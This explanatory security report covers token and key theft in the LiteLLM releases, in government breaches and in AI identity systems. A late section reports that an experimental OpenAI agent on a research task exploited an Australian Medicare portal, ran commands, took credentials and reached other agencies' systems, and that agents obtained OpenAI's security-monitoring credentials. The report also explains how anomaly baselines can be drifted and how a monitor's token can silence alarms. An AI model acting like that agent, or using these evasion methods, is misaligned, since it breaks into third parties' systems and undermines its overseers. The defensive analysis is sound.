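1. On 27 May a LiteLLM developer uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source tool that the company uses to run AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the upload and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
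2. On 10 October an unknown attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub access token there. Agents used it to propose code changes. It belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
3. At 22:11 that evening the attacker added code to temporary branches of two repositories. The code made GitHub's build service send out the access tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later.
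4. On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08, the attacker switched off the protection on the release code and changed the release process to take its source from "Berri-AI/litellm". The real repository is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen.
5. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.
6. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39, and the poisoned container images followed at 11:46.

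The office laptop rule should have stopped step 5, but the company had relaxed it earlier that week so that it could publish bug fixes more often. After the change, any two engineers could start and approve a release. GitHub checked for tokens from two accounts, so one person who had both was able to pass the check.

The malicious release also carried a valid signature because, according to LiteLLM, its pipeline "built, signed and published" it. Dholakia and Jaff had wanted signatures to let users verify that a release came from the company, and this release did come from it. To detect the tampering, a user would have had to check the build records, where researchers at the security company Socket found the name of the lookalike repository. In November LiteLLM began signing with short-lived keys instead of a stored one. This makes the signing key harder to steal, but an attacker who controls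 the release process can still get malicious code signed.

Like version 1.82.8, the October version ran whenever Python started. Help Net Security reports that it also took browser logins and the files in which coding agents such as Codex and Claude keep their credentials. It also tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database, though Socket cautions that this shows intent, not success. Removing the package with pip, the usual tool, would have started Python and run the malicious code again, so LiteLLM advised users to delete the files another way.

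LiteLLM's official container image was safe in March because it pinned its components to specific versions. In October the attacker published a malicious build of the image, and several of the image's most common tags, including "latest", pointed to it for 154 minutes. Customers who used the company's private registry were unaffected both times.

### Two explanations in two days

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM published a different explanation of the cause. It had found an unexpected user account on an internal gateway that was open to the internet. The company believed that an attacker had entered the gateway, probably through a recently patched flaw, and copied three engineers' GitHub tokens from its logs. Two days later, Jensen and Wang wrote that the attack had started with the master key and that some of the earlier assumptions had proved inaccurate or incomplete. The company left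 the first post online with a note saying so.

The earlier explanation calls for installing updates and no longer logging the text of AI responses. The later one calls for finding old keys that a colleague removed from view but never revoked, and access tokens with more permissions than their task needs. News articles from the first two days still give the earlier explanation.

The first account does describe a real risk. LiteLLM had seen Claude Code include users' GitHub tokens in text sent through the gateway, so a gateway that stores this text will also store the tokens. The company had also reported in March that a fault in its own logging could record API keys in readable form. People with access to the logs may then be able to use keys they were not authorized to see.

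The explanation of the March incident had changed in a similar way. LiteLLM suggested in its notice that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but Dholakia and Jaff later said that credentials had been stolen from the build system. First reports come out quickly because users need to know which version to remove, and they are usually reliable about the version but less reliable about the cause.

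### 104 minutes and five months

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Wiz counts about 49,000 downloads based on public PyPI statistics, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

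The true number of victims lies between these two figures. In March, the stolen archive contained about one domain for every 19 downloads. The same ratio would give about 2,600 domains in October, but this is a rough estimate because the October malware worked differently and the download figure excludes the container images.

The master key still worked 136 days after it leaked, when the attacker used it. The malicious release came 11 days later, almost five months after the leak. For most of that time, revoking the key would have prevented the attack.

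A faster response on 21 October could have reduced the damage but not prevented it. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the version 77 minutes after the report. If PyPI had acted immediately and downloads had come at an even pace, there would have been about 13,000 downloads instead of 49,000.

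Overwriting the upload in May did little to protect the key. GitHub can keep the replaced version available to anyone who knows its identifier, and thieves run programs that copy keys from new uploads within minutes. GitGuardian found that most of the working keys leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026, which suggests that LiteLLM's mistake is common.

A larger share of users may have been protected by pinned versions in October than in March. At LiteLLM's usual pace, users would have downloaded all versions about 100,000 times in the 46 minutes in March, so the malicious versions made up nearly half of downloads. In October, Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week implies about 237,000 in 104 minutes, and the malicious version made up about a fifth. The figures come from different sources and ignore the time of day, so the difference may not be real.

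### Using and reselling stolen AI access

Wiz saw the attacker begin testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the theft began. Martin counts this time from the upload, and Help Net Security counts it from when the data left the victims' machines. If Martin is right, the first test came at about 16:10 UTC, which gave an organisation that learned of the attack at the quarantine less than three hours to find the affected machines and replace their credentials.

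The attacker checked whether each account could use the AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting them. In a few cases, the attacker also listed the account's users, roles and access keys, information that could help someone get further into the victim's systems.

Wiz links the tests to LLMjacking, the use of stolen accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense. The thief can use the models directly or resell access to them. A reseller puts many stolen keys behind a gateway that works much like LiteLLM and sells customers access for less than the AI company charges. The customers never see the keys, and the gateway switches to another key when one stops working.

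In early 2025, Microsoft named members of a network it calls Storm-2139 in a lawsuit. It accused them of using leaked customer credentials to access AI services, including Microsoft's, and reselling the access with instructions for making harmful images. The provider's logs show these images under the name of the customer whose credentials were used, which can harm that customer more than the bill for the stolen usage.

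Sysdig, which coined the term LLMjacking in 2024, estimated that a stolen account could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. In this worst case, the thief uses the account to its limits all day. Prices have changed since the estimate. A spending limit on the account reduces the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

Criminals have a reason to test AI credentials first, as the October attacker did, because they can sell stolen AI access without further work. To profit from a company's stolen files, they have to find a buyer or demand a ransom.

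### Fake tools with familiar names

Attackers can also publish their own tool under a name that people trust. One package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, posed as an interface for OpenAI's Codex and stole its users' refresh tokens. A real interface for Codex also needs the user's credentials to work, so reading them doesn't show that a package is malicious. A scanner has to check where the package sends them.

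Removing the package doesn't revoke the refresh tokens, so the thief can keep exchanging them for new access tokens. An identity provider can make this theft easier to detect by replacing the refresh token at every use. If the thief and the user both present the same token, the provider can detect the copy and cancel the session.

Someone also set up a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, where Unit 42 had warned of uploads with official branding. A repository can contain scripts as well as model weights, and if a visitor follows its instructions to run one, the script can read everything on the machine that the visitor can. Checking a file's fingerprint doesn't help a visitor who mistakes the fake page for the official one, because the visitor will compare it with the wrong fingerprint.

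### Where each theft could have stopped

Controls from the design analysis could have interrupted most of these thefts at more than one point.

| Theft | Link in the chain | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Attackers use the Trivy project's token | Revoking all exposed credentials together | No poisoned scanner |
| March | The scanner reads LiteLLM's release credentials | Keeping credentials on a separate machine | Nothing for the scanner to steal |
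| March | Attackers upload to PyPI | A short-lived access token for each release | The stolen credential would have expired |
| October | The attacker enters the Agent Platform | Revoking the master key in May | No way in by this route |
| October | The platform's access token opens every repository | Limiting the token to proposing changes in named repositories | No access to the release process |
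| October | The attacker approves the release | Approval from a registered device | A second stolen token would not be enough |
| Both | Thieves use the victims' credentials | One-hour lifetimes | The October credentials would have expired before the first test |
| Fake Codex interface | The thief exchanges the refresh token | Proof of possession with a key in secure hardware | The refresh token would not work on the thief's computer |

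The strongest control against the March attack would have been a short-lived access token for each release. The attackers published the malicious version of LiteLLM five days after they poisoned Trivy, by which time such a token would almost certainly have expired. The scanner and the publishing step also have to run in separate environments, because malicious code in a job that does both can request a new token and use it immediately. LiteLLM adopted both measures after March. According to MEXC, about 45,000 projects on PyPI had already switched to Trusted Publishing, which issues short-lived tokens, by November 2025.

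Shorter lifetimes on the GitHub tokens would have helped less in the October theft, because the attacker could have used the master key to get a new token from the platform. Revoking that key was the simplest remedy, but it depended on someone remembering to do it. A 90-day expiry would have disabled the key automatically by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

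A narrower GitHub token would have helped even with the master key still valid. The agents only needed to propose changes, each of which a person could have reviewed, but the platform held an owner's token. This is an example of the over-broad scope that Ganesan found in incidents with coding agents. The token was also an OAuth token, which Skverer's survey counted as an alternative to fixed keys. OAuth tokens can be short-lived, but those that GitHub's command-line tool creates have no fixed expiry date by default, so a thief can use them much like API keys.

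The one-hour lifetime in the table would have protected the AWS credentials in October because the attacker waited more than four hours before using them. OpenAI's agents waited far less time at Hugging Face. AI providers' API keys have no such lifetime, so it is more practical to set a spending limit and restrict which network addresses can use them.

Token controls don't prevent someone from running a fake repository's script. Such a script has little to steal if people try out unfamiliar models in a container that holds no credentials and can connect only to approved addresses.

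## Government breaches through forged and stolen tokens

Government agencies sign their staff in with the same kinds of credentials that thieves stole from LiteLLM's users. Between 2020 and 2024, attackers linked to foreign states used stolen keys or certificates to enter US agencies at least three times, apparently without AI. Official bodies described each of these breaches, so the evidence is firmer than for most thefts through AI tools. Two later cases involved AI. In 2025, a US government employee leaked a key to xAI's models, and in June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health portal.

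### SolarWinds: forged sign-in statements

In 2020, attackers placed malicious code in Orion, a network management program made by the US company SolarWinds, and customers installed the compromised software. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in April 2021, according to an update to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*.

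Orion gave the attackers a foothold in a victim's own network, but much of what they wanted, such as email, was in Microsoft's cloud. Many organisations run their own identity provider and have it vouch for staff to the cloud, using assertions in a format called SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). The provider signs these with the private key of a token-signing certificate. As Microsoft described it, the attack went roughly like this:

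1. The malicious code lets the attackers into the network, where they obtain administrator rights.
2. They use those rights to get at the organisation's token-signing certificate.
3. They write a SAML assertion that names any user they choose, including a highly privileged one, and sign it.
4. They present the assertion to the cloud service, which trusts the certificate and opens that user's account.

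Microsoft 365 did not require a second factor because the identity provider handles that check, and the attackers had bypassed the provider by forging the assertion. According to guidance from the security company Mandiant, reproduced by The Cyber Post, the method requires neither the user's password nor the second factor. Giving every employee a hardware key would therefore not have protected an agency at this stage.

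Mandiant also described a variant in which the attackers add their own identity provider to those the victim's cloud account trusts, which lets them sign assertions with their own key. An agency that replaced its stolen certificate would still be open to these assertions until someone noticed and removed the extra provider.

The attackers often used forged tokens to get more durable access. CISA found, in an alert reprinted by HSToday, that they used additional credentials and API access to reach cloud resources. In an update to *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (Burns, McWhirt and colleagues, 2021), Mandiant warned about a role that lets one account act as others. Its holder can control every mailbox in the organisation, and the abuse is hard to detect. Investigators therefore had to check roles, trusted providers and application credentials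 as well as the certificate.

The forged assertions had valid signatures, but Microsoft reported other anomalies in some SAML tokens signed with customers' certificates and presented to its cloud. An organisation can check for forgeries by comparing the sign-ins its cloud service accepted with those its own identity provider recorded. A forged assertion has no matching entry at the provider, unless the attackers have also altered the provider's logs. This comparison usually happens after the sign-in, so it can shorten an intrusion but not prevent it.

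CISA's alert covered the attackers' activity in Microsoft's cloud regardless of how they first got in. It is therefore good evidence of what they did after gaining access, but not of how many victims they compromised through the Orion software. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* confirms that the group behind the Orion compromise moved into Microsoft cloud environments and set up access that was difficult to detect.

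### Storm-0558: one key for many organisations

The SolarWinds attackers needed a separate certificate for each organisation whose users they wanted to impersonate. In 2023 a group associated with China, known as Storm-0558, entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations using tokens signed with a single key. Microsoft had generated the key for sign-ins to personal accounts, but Exchange Online, its hosted email service for organisations, also accepted tokens signed with it for government mailboxes.

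A service has to check two things about a signature. Suppose *K* is the set of public keys that may vouch for government mail accounts. The mail service should accept a credential only if

Verify(*p*, *m*, *s*) succeeds and *p* belongs to *K*.

A service should accept a token only if its signature is valid and the key's holder has the authority to vouch for the account. The forged tokens had valid signatures, and the service accepted them without enforcing the second condition. NIST's advice to confine each signing key to its own environment addresses this mistake.

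The intrusion affected more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. They included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

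The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel under the US Department of Homeland Security, investigated the case and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, dated 20 March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and what it called an inadequate security culture. According to Urgent Communications, the Board found that Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management, and it urged the company to publish a plan for fundamental reforms.

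How the attackers obtained the key remains unknown, so it is hard to say which protection for the key would have worked. A hardware security module would have stopped someone who copied the key from a file or a computer's memory, but not someone who could use Microsoft's signing system itself. The finding that the intrusion was preventable still holds, because a mail service that rejected consumer keys would have rejected the forged tokens however the attackers obtained the key.

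After SolarWinds, an agency could replace its own certificate. In the Microsoft breach, only Microsoft could replace the key and correct the check in its mail service, so the Board directed its criticism at the company.

### A support company's key at the US Treasury

The Treasury breach of December 2024 did not depend on a forged signature. The attackers used an API key that belonged to BeyondTrust, a company whose Remote Support product lets technical staff connect to employees' computers. The hosted version of the product runs on BeyondTrust's own cloud systems. Cybersecurity Help's *BeyondTrust December 2024 breach linked to compromised infrastructure API key* and a government advisory, WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), support the following sequence:

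1. The attackers used a flaw in another company's application to enter a BeyondTrust account at Amazon Web Services.
2. There they obtained an infrastructure API key for the hosted Remote Support service.
3. They used the key to reset local passwords in some customers' copies of the service. A local password belongs to the application itself, so it works without the customer's identity provider.
4. They entered the Treasury's copy and reached employees' computers.

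The Treasury told the leaders of the Senate banking committee in a letter that the key had helped the hackers override the service's security and gain remote access to several workstations, according to OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). The department attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group (TechTarget, 2024). The attackers also obtained unclassified documents.

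The Treasury's own sign-in rules gave little protection against an attack through its support tool. Such a tool needs deep access to staff computers, and the supplier held a key that could reset the passwords protecting that access. A stricter second factor at the Treasury's identity provider would not have helped if the attackers signed in with a local password. Much of IR 8587 would not have applied either, because the stolen credential was an API key.

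BeyondTrust said the incident affected 17 customers of the hosted service, and officials found no other federal agency among the victims. The investigation also uncovered two flaws in BeyondTrust's products, which CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws. Cybersecurity Help reports that attackers used both flaws in this intrusion but does not explain at which stage, so it is unclear whether the API key alone would have been enough.

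According to Wiz, the supplier, BeyondTrust, saw unusual activity on 2 December, established by 5 December that an attacker had the API key, and revoked it. The Treasury learned of the breach on 8 December, six days after the first sign. Revoking an API key cuts off everything that uses it, including the supplier's own programs, so a company has some reason to be sure before it acts.

### A token that could cross between organisations

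Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, manages accounts for a very large number of organisations. Each organisation has a tenant, a separate area with its own users, administrators and rules. In 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from one tenant could give access to others. He described the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, in *One Token to rule them all*.

The flaw combined Actor tokens, which are undocumented credentials that Microsoft's services use when one calls another on a user's behalf, with the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing accounts in Entra ID. Mollema told The Stack that he requested an Actor token in his own test tenant and could use it with the older interface to act as a user in someone else's tenant. He could then have done anything that a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant, can do, including creating accounts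 with any permissions and using them to reach the organisation's email and cloud servers.

Microsoft had issued the token and its signature was genuine, but the service did not check whether the token came from the tenant whose accounts it was being used to open. Customers could not make up for this with conditional access policies, which can refuse a sign-in from an unfamiliar device or network, because actor tokens were exempt from them. NIST advises against relying on a valid token alone, but this works only if the extra checks apply to every kind of token a service accepts.

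This flaw could have given an attacker control of whole organisations, whereas Storm-0558 got into mailboxes. SecurityWeek adds that the flaw may not have reached national cloud deployments, the separate versions of Microsoft's cloud that some governments use. Agencies in the ordinary commercial cloud would not have had that protection.

No exploitation of CVE-2025-55241 is publicly known, and ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reports that attackers do not appear to have used it. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241*, gives the severity as 10 out of 10 and includes a CISA entry of 23 September 2025 that lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept exists. However, according to SecurityWeek, an attack would have left no trace, so a victim could not rule one out by searching its logs. Microsoft may have had its own records that would settle the question, but outsiders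 cannot check them.

Mollema reported the flaw on the day he found it. Microsoft fixed it within days and later blocked applications from requesting Actor tokens for the older interface. BornCity's *Vulnerability CVE-2025-55241 in Entra ID enabled global admin takeover in tenants* dates the repair to July 2025, Microsoft's brief notice to 4 September and Mollema's full account to 17 September. Customers did not have to install anything, but for about two months after the repair they had no reason to check whether anyone had used the flaw against them.

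### A government employee's key to xAI's models

Government staff can leak AI companies' keys just as other developers can. On 14 July 2025 KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that Marko Elez had published a private API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. According to Harris (2025), in *DOGE API key leak*, he had uploaded a script containing the key, agent.py, to a public GitHub repository on 13 July, and GitGuardian found it.

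Anyone who had the key could send requests to at least 52 of xAI's language models, according to CPO Magazine. The magazine also reports that Elez's code was taken down soon after someone alerted him by email, but that the key still worked the next day. LiteLLM made the same mistake with its master key ten months later.

These accounts agree on the main facts, and the key kept working, which shows that the exposure was real. They do not establish that anyone misused the key. It gave access to a company's models, not to government records. KrebsOnSecurity was concerned because Elez had access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. His careless upload of one key is a reason to ask how he handles others, but it is not evidence that those databases leaked.

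An earlier case fits this section less clearly. In May 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a private xAI key had been on GitHub for two months and had exposed models made for SpaceX and Tesla. The headline described the person responsible as an xAI developer, but the site's July article called the person another DOGE employee.

### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with totals for Australian health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The task was part of internal training and evaluation, and the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

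Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am Australian time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but OpenAI and the tabled documents put the intrusion in June.

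The agent apparently did not need a stolen token to get in. OpenAI told Services Australia in its first notice that the method worked "without a private account or password". The failure was in the portal's handling of requests, so shorter token lifetimes or proof of possession would not have stopped the agent.

It is not publicly known whether the agent obtained a token once inside. In its first notice, on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a later OpenAI statement that lists credentials, internal files and overall statistics among the things the model retrieved. The model also ran commands and wrote files on the server. Playtech's *OpenAI explică oficial cum agentul său a spart un portal* notes that OpenAI had not said whose credentials these were,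 what they allowed or whether they worked on other systems. They could have been access tokens, API keys or database passwords. Nobody has published evidence that they were used in a further attack.

OpenAI and the Australian government say that the agent did not reach individual patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since made it public. These statements describe what the agent took, which depended on what it was looking for. An attacker with other aims would have had the same ability to run commands on the server.

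In another incident that OpenAI disclosed, its agents found an exposed access key to a reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible the agency meant this information to be. In New South Wales, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser, and the system returned configuration details, operational logs and website metadata. A credential that everyone receives does not identify anyone, so the service has to limit what it allows. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI later added that a model had used specially written queries to work out hidden details of a database on fires in the state's national parks.

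After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing past training and test runs and found the Medicare intrusion, which Australia's own monitoring had missed. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the intrusion nine days after the email.

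Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable. He said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). KBIA reports that the investigation would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed the sites without authorisation and apologised. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and says its current monitoring would have detected the activity.

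The tabled emails document the timeline unusually well, but most public information about the agent's actions still comes from OpenAI. The company has already corrected its statements about credentials, so a published examination of the server's logs would be valuable.

### The cases compared

| Case | What was stolen or forged | Which check failed | How it was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Token-signing certificates, used to forge SAML assertions | Protection of the certificate; the cloud service's signature check worked as designed | The security company FireEye found the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network |
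| Storm-0558, 2023 | A consumer signing key, used to forge tokens for mailboxes | Whether the key could vouch for government accounts | Not by the mail service's token checks, which the forgeries passed |
| US Treasury, 2024 | BeyondTrust's API key, used to reset passwords | The key was enough to reset passwords, whoever held it | BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity |
| CVE-2025-55241, 2025 | Nothing, as far as is known; a researcher used a token from his own tenant | Whether the token came from the tenant it opened | The researcher reported it |
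| xAI key, 2025 | An API key that a government employee published | Nobody revoked the key when the code came down | GitGuardian found it in public code |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Credentials of an undisclosed kind, taken after entry | The server ran instructions from a public page | OpenAI reviewed its past test runs |
| Victorian health reporting system, 2026 | An exposed access key | Unclear, because the intended limits on access are not public | OpenAI's same review |

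## AI in government identity and access management

Governments also use AI to verify identities and look for intruders. A stolen token affects these uses differently because some checks run before an identity provider issues a token and others run while someone is using it. The examples here come from the United States, where agencies publish lists of their AI systems, and other governments' practices may differ.

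### What US agencies use

The General Services Administration (GSA) provides buildings, purchasing and shared technology to the rest of the federal government. Three entries in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, last updated in April 2026, relate to identity, and GSA describes all three as deployed.

Members of the public use Login.gov to sign in to many federal websites. When someone enrols, its software examines a photo of their identity document, compares the portrait on it with a selfie and checks whether the selfie shows a live person.

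The other two are phases of a threat detection system. In the first phase, GSA uses machine learning tools from Elastic and Amazon to find unusual changes over time in its system logs. In the second, it combines those results with data on how users behave and how machines communicate, then ranks the threats so that security staff see the most serious ones first. This is behaviour analytics, but it is used for general security and is not part of a sign-in system.

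GSA's *FICAM Architecture* (2023) is the main framework for managing the accounts of government employees, contractors and partners. One of its objectives, which agencies may not yet have met, is to monitor users' behaviour to make "adaptive and risk-based decisions" about access. According to the framework, most agencies grant access based on a person's role and are moving towards finer distinctions.

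| Function | When it runs | What GSA's documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching | When a person enrols | In use at Login.gov |
| Risk scoring of sign-ins | At sign-in, and sometimes at later requests | An objective for federal agencies, with no entry in the inventory |
| Behaviour analytics | During a session or afterwards, on logs | In use for general threat detection |
| Reviews of access rights | Periodically | No entry in the inventory |

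GSA may still use these functions despite the two missing entries. It lists ready-made commercial AI products separately, and an identity service bought from a supplier may include risk scoring as a standard feature. The inventory gives each system's purpose and stage but no error rates, so it does not show how well the systems work.

Official statements about identity systems have also been wrong. In 2024 Login.gov gained certification for IAL2, the second of three levels of identity verification in NIST's guidelines. More than a year and a half earlier, a watchdog had found that GSA was misleading other agencies by falsely claiming to meet this standard, according to Government Executive (2024).

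### Face matching and the token that comes later

In an early audit, GAO, which examines federal programmes for Congress, described Login.gov's identity checks as non-biometric. In a later audit, it gave comparing a person's face with their photo ID as an example of how the service confirms identity. In its inventory, GSA attributes the change to NIST's rules for checking people remotely, which GSA believes effectively require AI.

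Face matching protects against someone who tries to enrol under another person's name with a stolen or forged document. The check happens once, and the person then signs in with a passphrase and a second authenticator, as Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition* describes. Login.gov confirms their identity to the agency whose website they want to use.

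Someone who copies a token during one of these later visits does not have to pass the face check. A more accurate face matcher would not prevent this, because the session belongs to a correctly identified person. Someone with the provider's signing key can forge its statements for any account and, if those statements include how thoroughly the provider checked the user, can claim the strictest check.

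An agency could ask for a new selfie before a risky step, such as changing the bank account that receives a benefit. A thief with only the token would fail this check, but malware on the victim's phone could wait until the victim passed the check and then alter the request.

GSA had not named the supplier of its matching software when Login.gov gained its certification. Biometric Update reports that a GSA representative said the software was among the best performers in NIST's evaluations, but outsiders cannot look up the result without knowing the product.

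### Scoring a session that looks valid

GSA's framework illustrates risk-adaptive access with an employee who can open her email from any managed device at her assigned workplace, but only from a government device elsewhere. This fixed rule needs no AI, whereas a machine-learning version would use past sign-ins to estimate the probability that the current one is fraudulent, and would require more proof of identity above some threshold.

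Such a score usually comes into play when the identity provider applies its policy and asks the user to authenticate (steps 3 and 4 of the sign-in described at the start). A stolen access token enters at step 5, so the thief skips the score unless the mail server calculates one of its own. Even then, the server has lost its best evidence, because it never asks the thief for a password or hardware key. It has to rely on weaker signals:

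- Place: a request from an unfamiliar country is suspicious, but a thief can rent a connection in the victim's city. Honest staff travel, and many connect through a VPN that hides where they are.
- Device: a browser sends a description of itself with each request, which a thief can copy along with the token. A registered device that proves it holds a secret key is much stronger evidence, but this is a cryptographic check and needs no AI.
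- Pace: a script that opens 500 messages in a minute stands out, so a patient thief slows it down.

Malware that works through the victim's own laptop automatically matches the user's usual location and device. Programs are even harder to score for risk because they have no office or working hours, and a cloud provider may change their network addresses every day.

### How an intruder becomes normal

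A behaviour analytics system must keep learning what is normal for each account, since people change jobs and projects, and an intruder can exploit this continued learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official usually opens 100 files a day. The system raises an alarm if the day's total exceeds 1.5 times the usual number. Each night it calculates a new usual number from nine parts of the old one and one part of that day's total. An intruder who keeps the total just under the limit raises the usual number by nearly 5% a day:

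0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05

After 30 days, the system treats about 430 files a day as normal and allows almost 650, and no single day has looked unusual. If the intruder was already present when the system began learning, even the first baseline would be wrong.

Slower learning limits how fast the usual number can grow. If each day counted for 1% of that number, it could grow by only 0.5% a day, or 16% in 30 days. But an official who moved to a busier job would set off alarms for months. An agency can also set a fixed ceiling or compare the official with colleagues who do the same work.

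This method takes weeks, so a thief with a single one-hour access token cannot use it. It works for someone who has a signing key or a refresh token that nobody revokes. A thief with a signing key can sign in as anyone, though, and would find it easier to read 20 files from each of 500 accounts. That yields 10,000 files and raises each account's activity by only a fifth.

### Why most alarms would be false

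Even a good detector has trouble with an event as rare as token theft. In a hypothetical government network with a million token uses a day, 20 of them thefts, a detector that flags 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest uses would catch 18 thefts and raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. MeriTalk's *Login.gov Officially Launches Facial Recognition Tech* gives GSA's figure of nearly 300 million sign-ins a year, or about 820,000 a day.

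- True alarms: 90% of 20 is 18.
- False alarms: 0.1% of 999,980 is about 1,000.

Only 18 of about 1,018 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, the agency needs 21 analysts working eight hours a day to get through them all, and they will find one theft for every 57 alarms. In general, if *t* is the share of uses that are thefts, *d* the share of thefts that the detector flags and *f* the share of honest uses that it flags,

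share of alarms that are real = *dt* / (*dt* + *f*(1 − *t*))

Catching every theft would barely help, because only 20 of 1,020 alarms, or about 2%, would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 15%. A vendor that advertises only a detection rate therefore leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters more to the buyer.

Agencies can reduce false alarms by requiring a second signal. Suppose an unregistered device appears in 80% of thefts and 1% of honest uses. If the agency investigates only alarms that also involve such a device, about 14 true and 10 false ones remain each day, which one analyst could handle. But the agency would then miss about six thefts a day instead of two. The calculation also assumes that the two signals are independent for honest users, but an official travelling abroad may well trigger both by borrowing a laptop. Ranking threats,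 as GSA does, is another way to manage the volume, but a theft that ranks low may also get no attention.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. With 20,000 staff, the million daily uses come to 50 per person, and each person would cause a false alarm about once every 20 working days. Locking the account each time would be intolerable, but asking the person to sign in again would be a small nuisance, and a thief who has only the token could not do it. A detector can therefore be worth having even if 98% of its alarms are false, provided that the service ends the session when nobody signs in. This does not work for programs, which have no one to sign in for them.

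### Access reviews and the AI's own token

In an access review, managers check whether each account still needs its rights. Software can help by comparing an account with those of colleagues in the same job, or by listing rights that nobody has used for months. But if a thief with a stolen token uses an old right to read a database, the right appears to be in use, and the software is less likely to recommend removing it.

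Access reviews are too infrequent to stop a theft in progress, but by removing rights an account doesn't need, they make a token stolen from it later less useful to an attacker. The owner's token in LiteLLM's agent platform is the kind of excess access that a review should catch.

A monitoring system also needs its own credentials. It must read logs from many services to compare users across an agency, and some systems can disable accounts. A thief who steals the system's access token gets the same rights. A token with read access lets the thief learn which activity raises alarms, and the logs may contain other credentials. If the token also permits actions, the thief can dismiss alarms or lock out the security staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face later obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

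*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), notes an elevated risk for agents that analyse security data, because the data are sensitive. An agency can reduce the risk by giving separate tokens to the part of the agent that reads logs and the part that disables accounts, and by sending a copy of every alarm to a place that neither part can alter.

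GSA's inventory also lists USAi.gov, which concentrates access in a similar way. It lets other agencies deploy chatbots and, like an AI gateway, gives their programs access to a set of models through a standard interface. The inventory does not describe the system's credentials. If agencies' programs use API keys, a leaked key could let an outsider run models under an agency's name. Similarly, a government employee published an xAI key that could have let outsiders run that company's models.

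### A missing case

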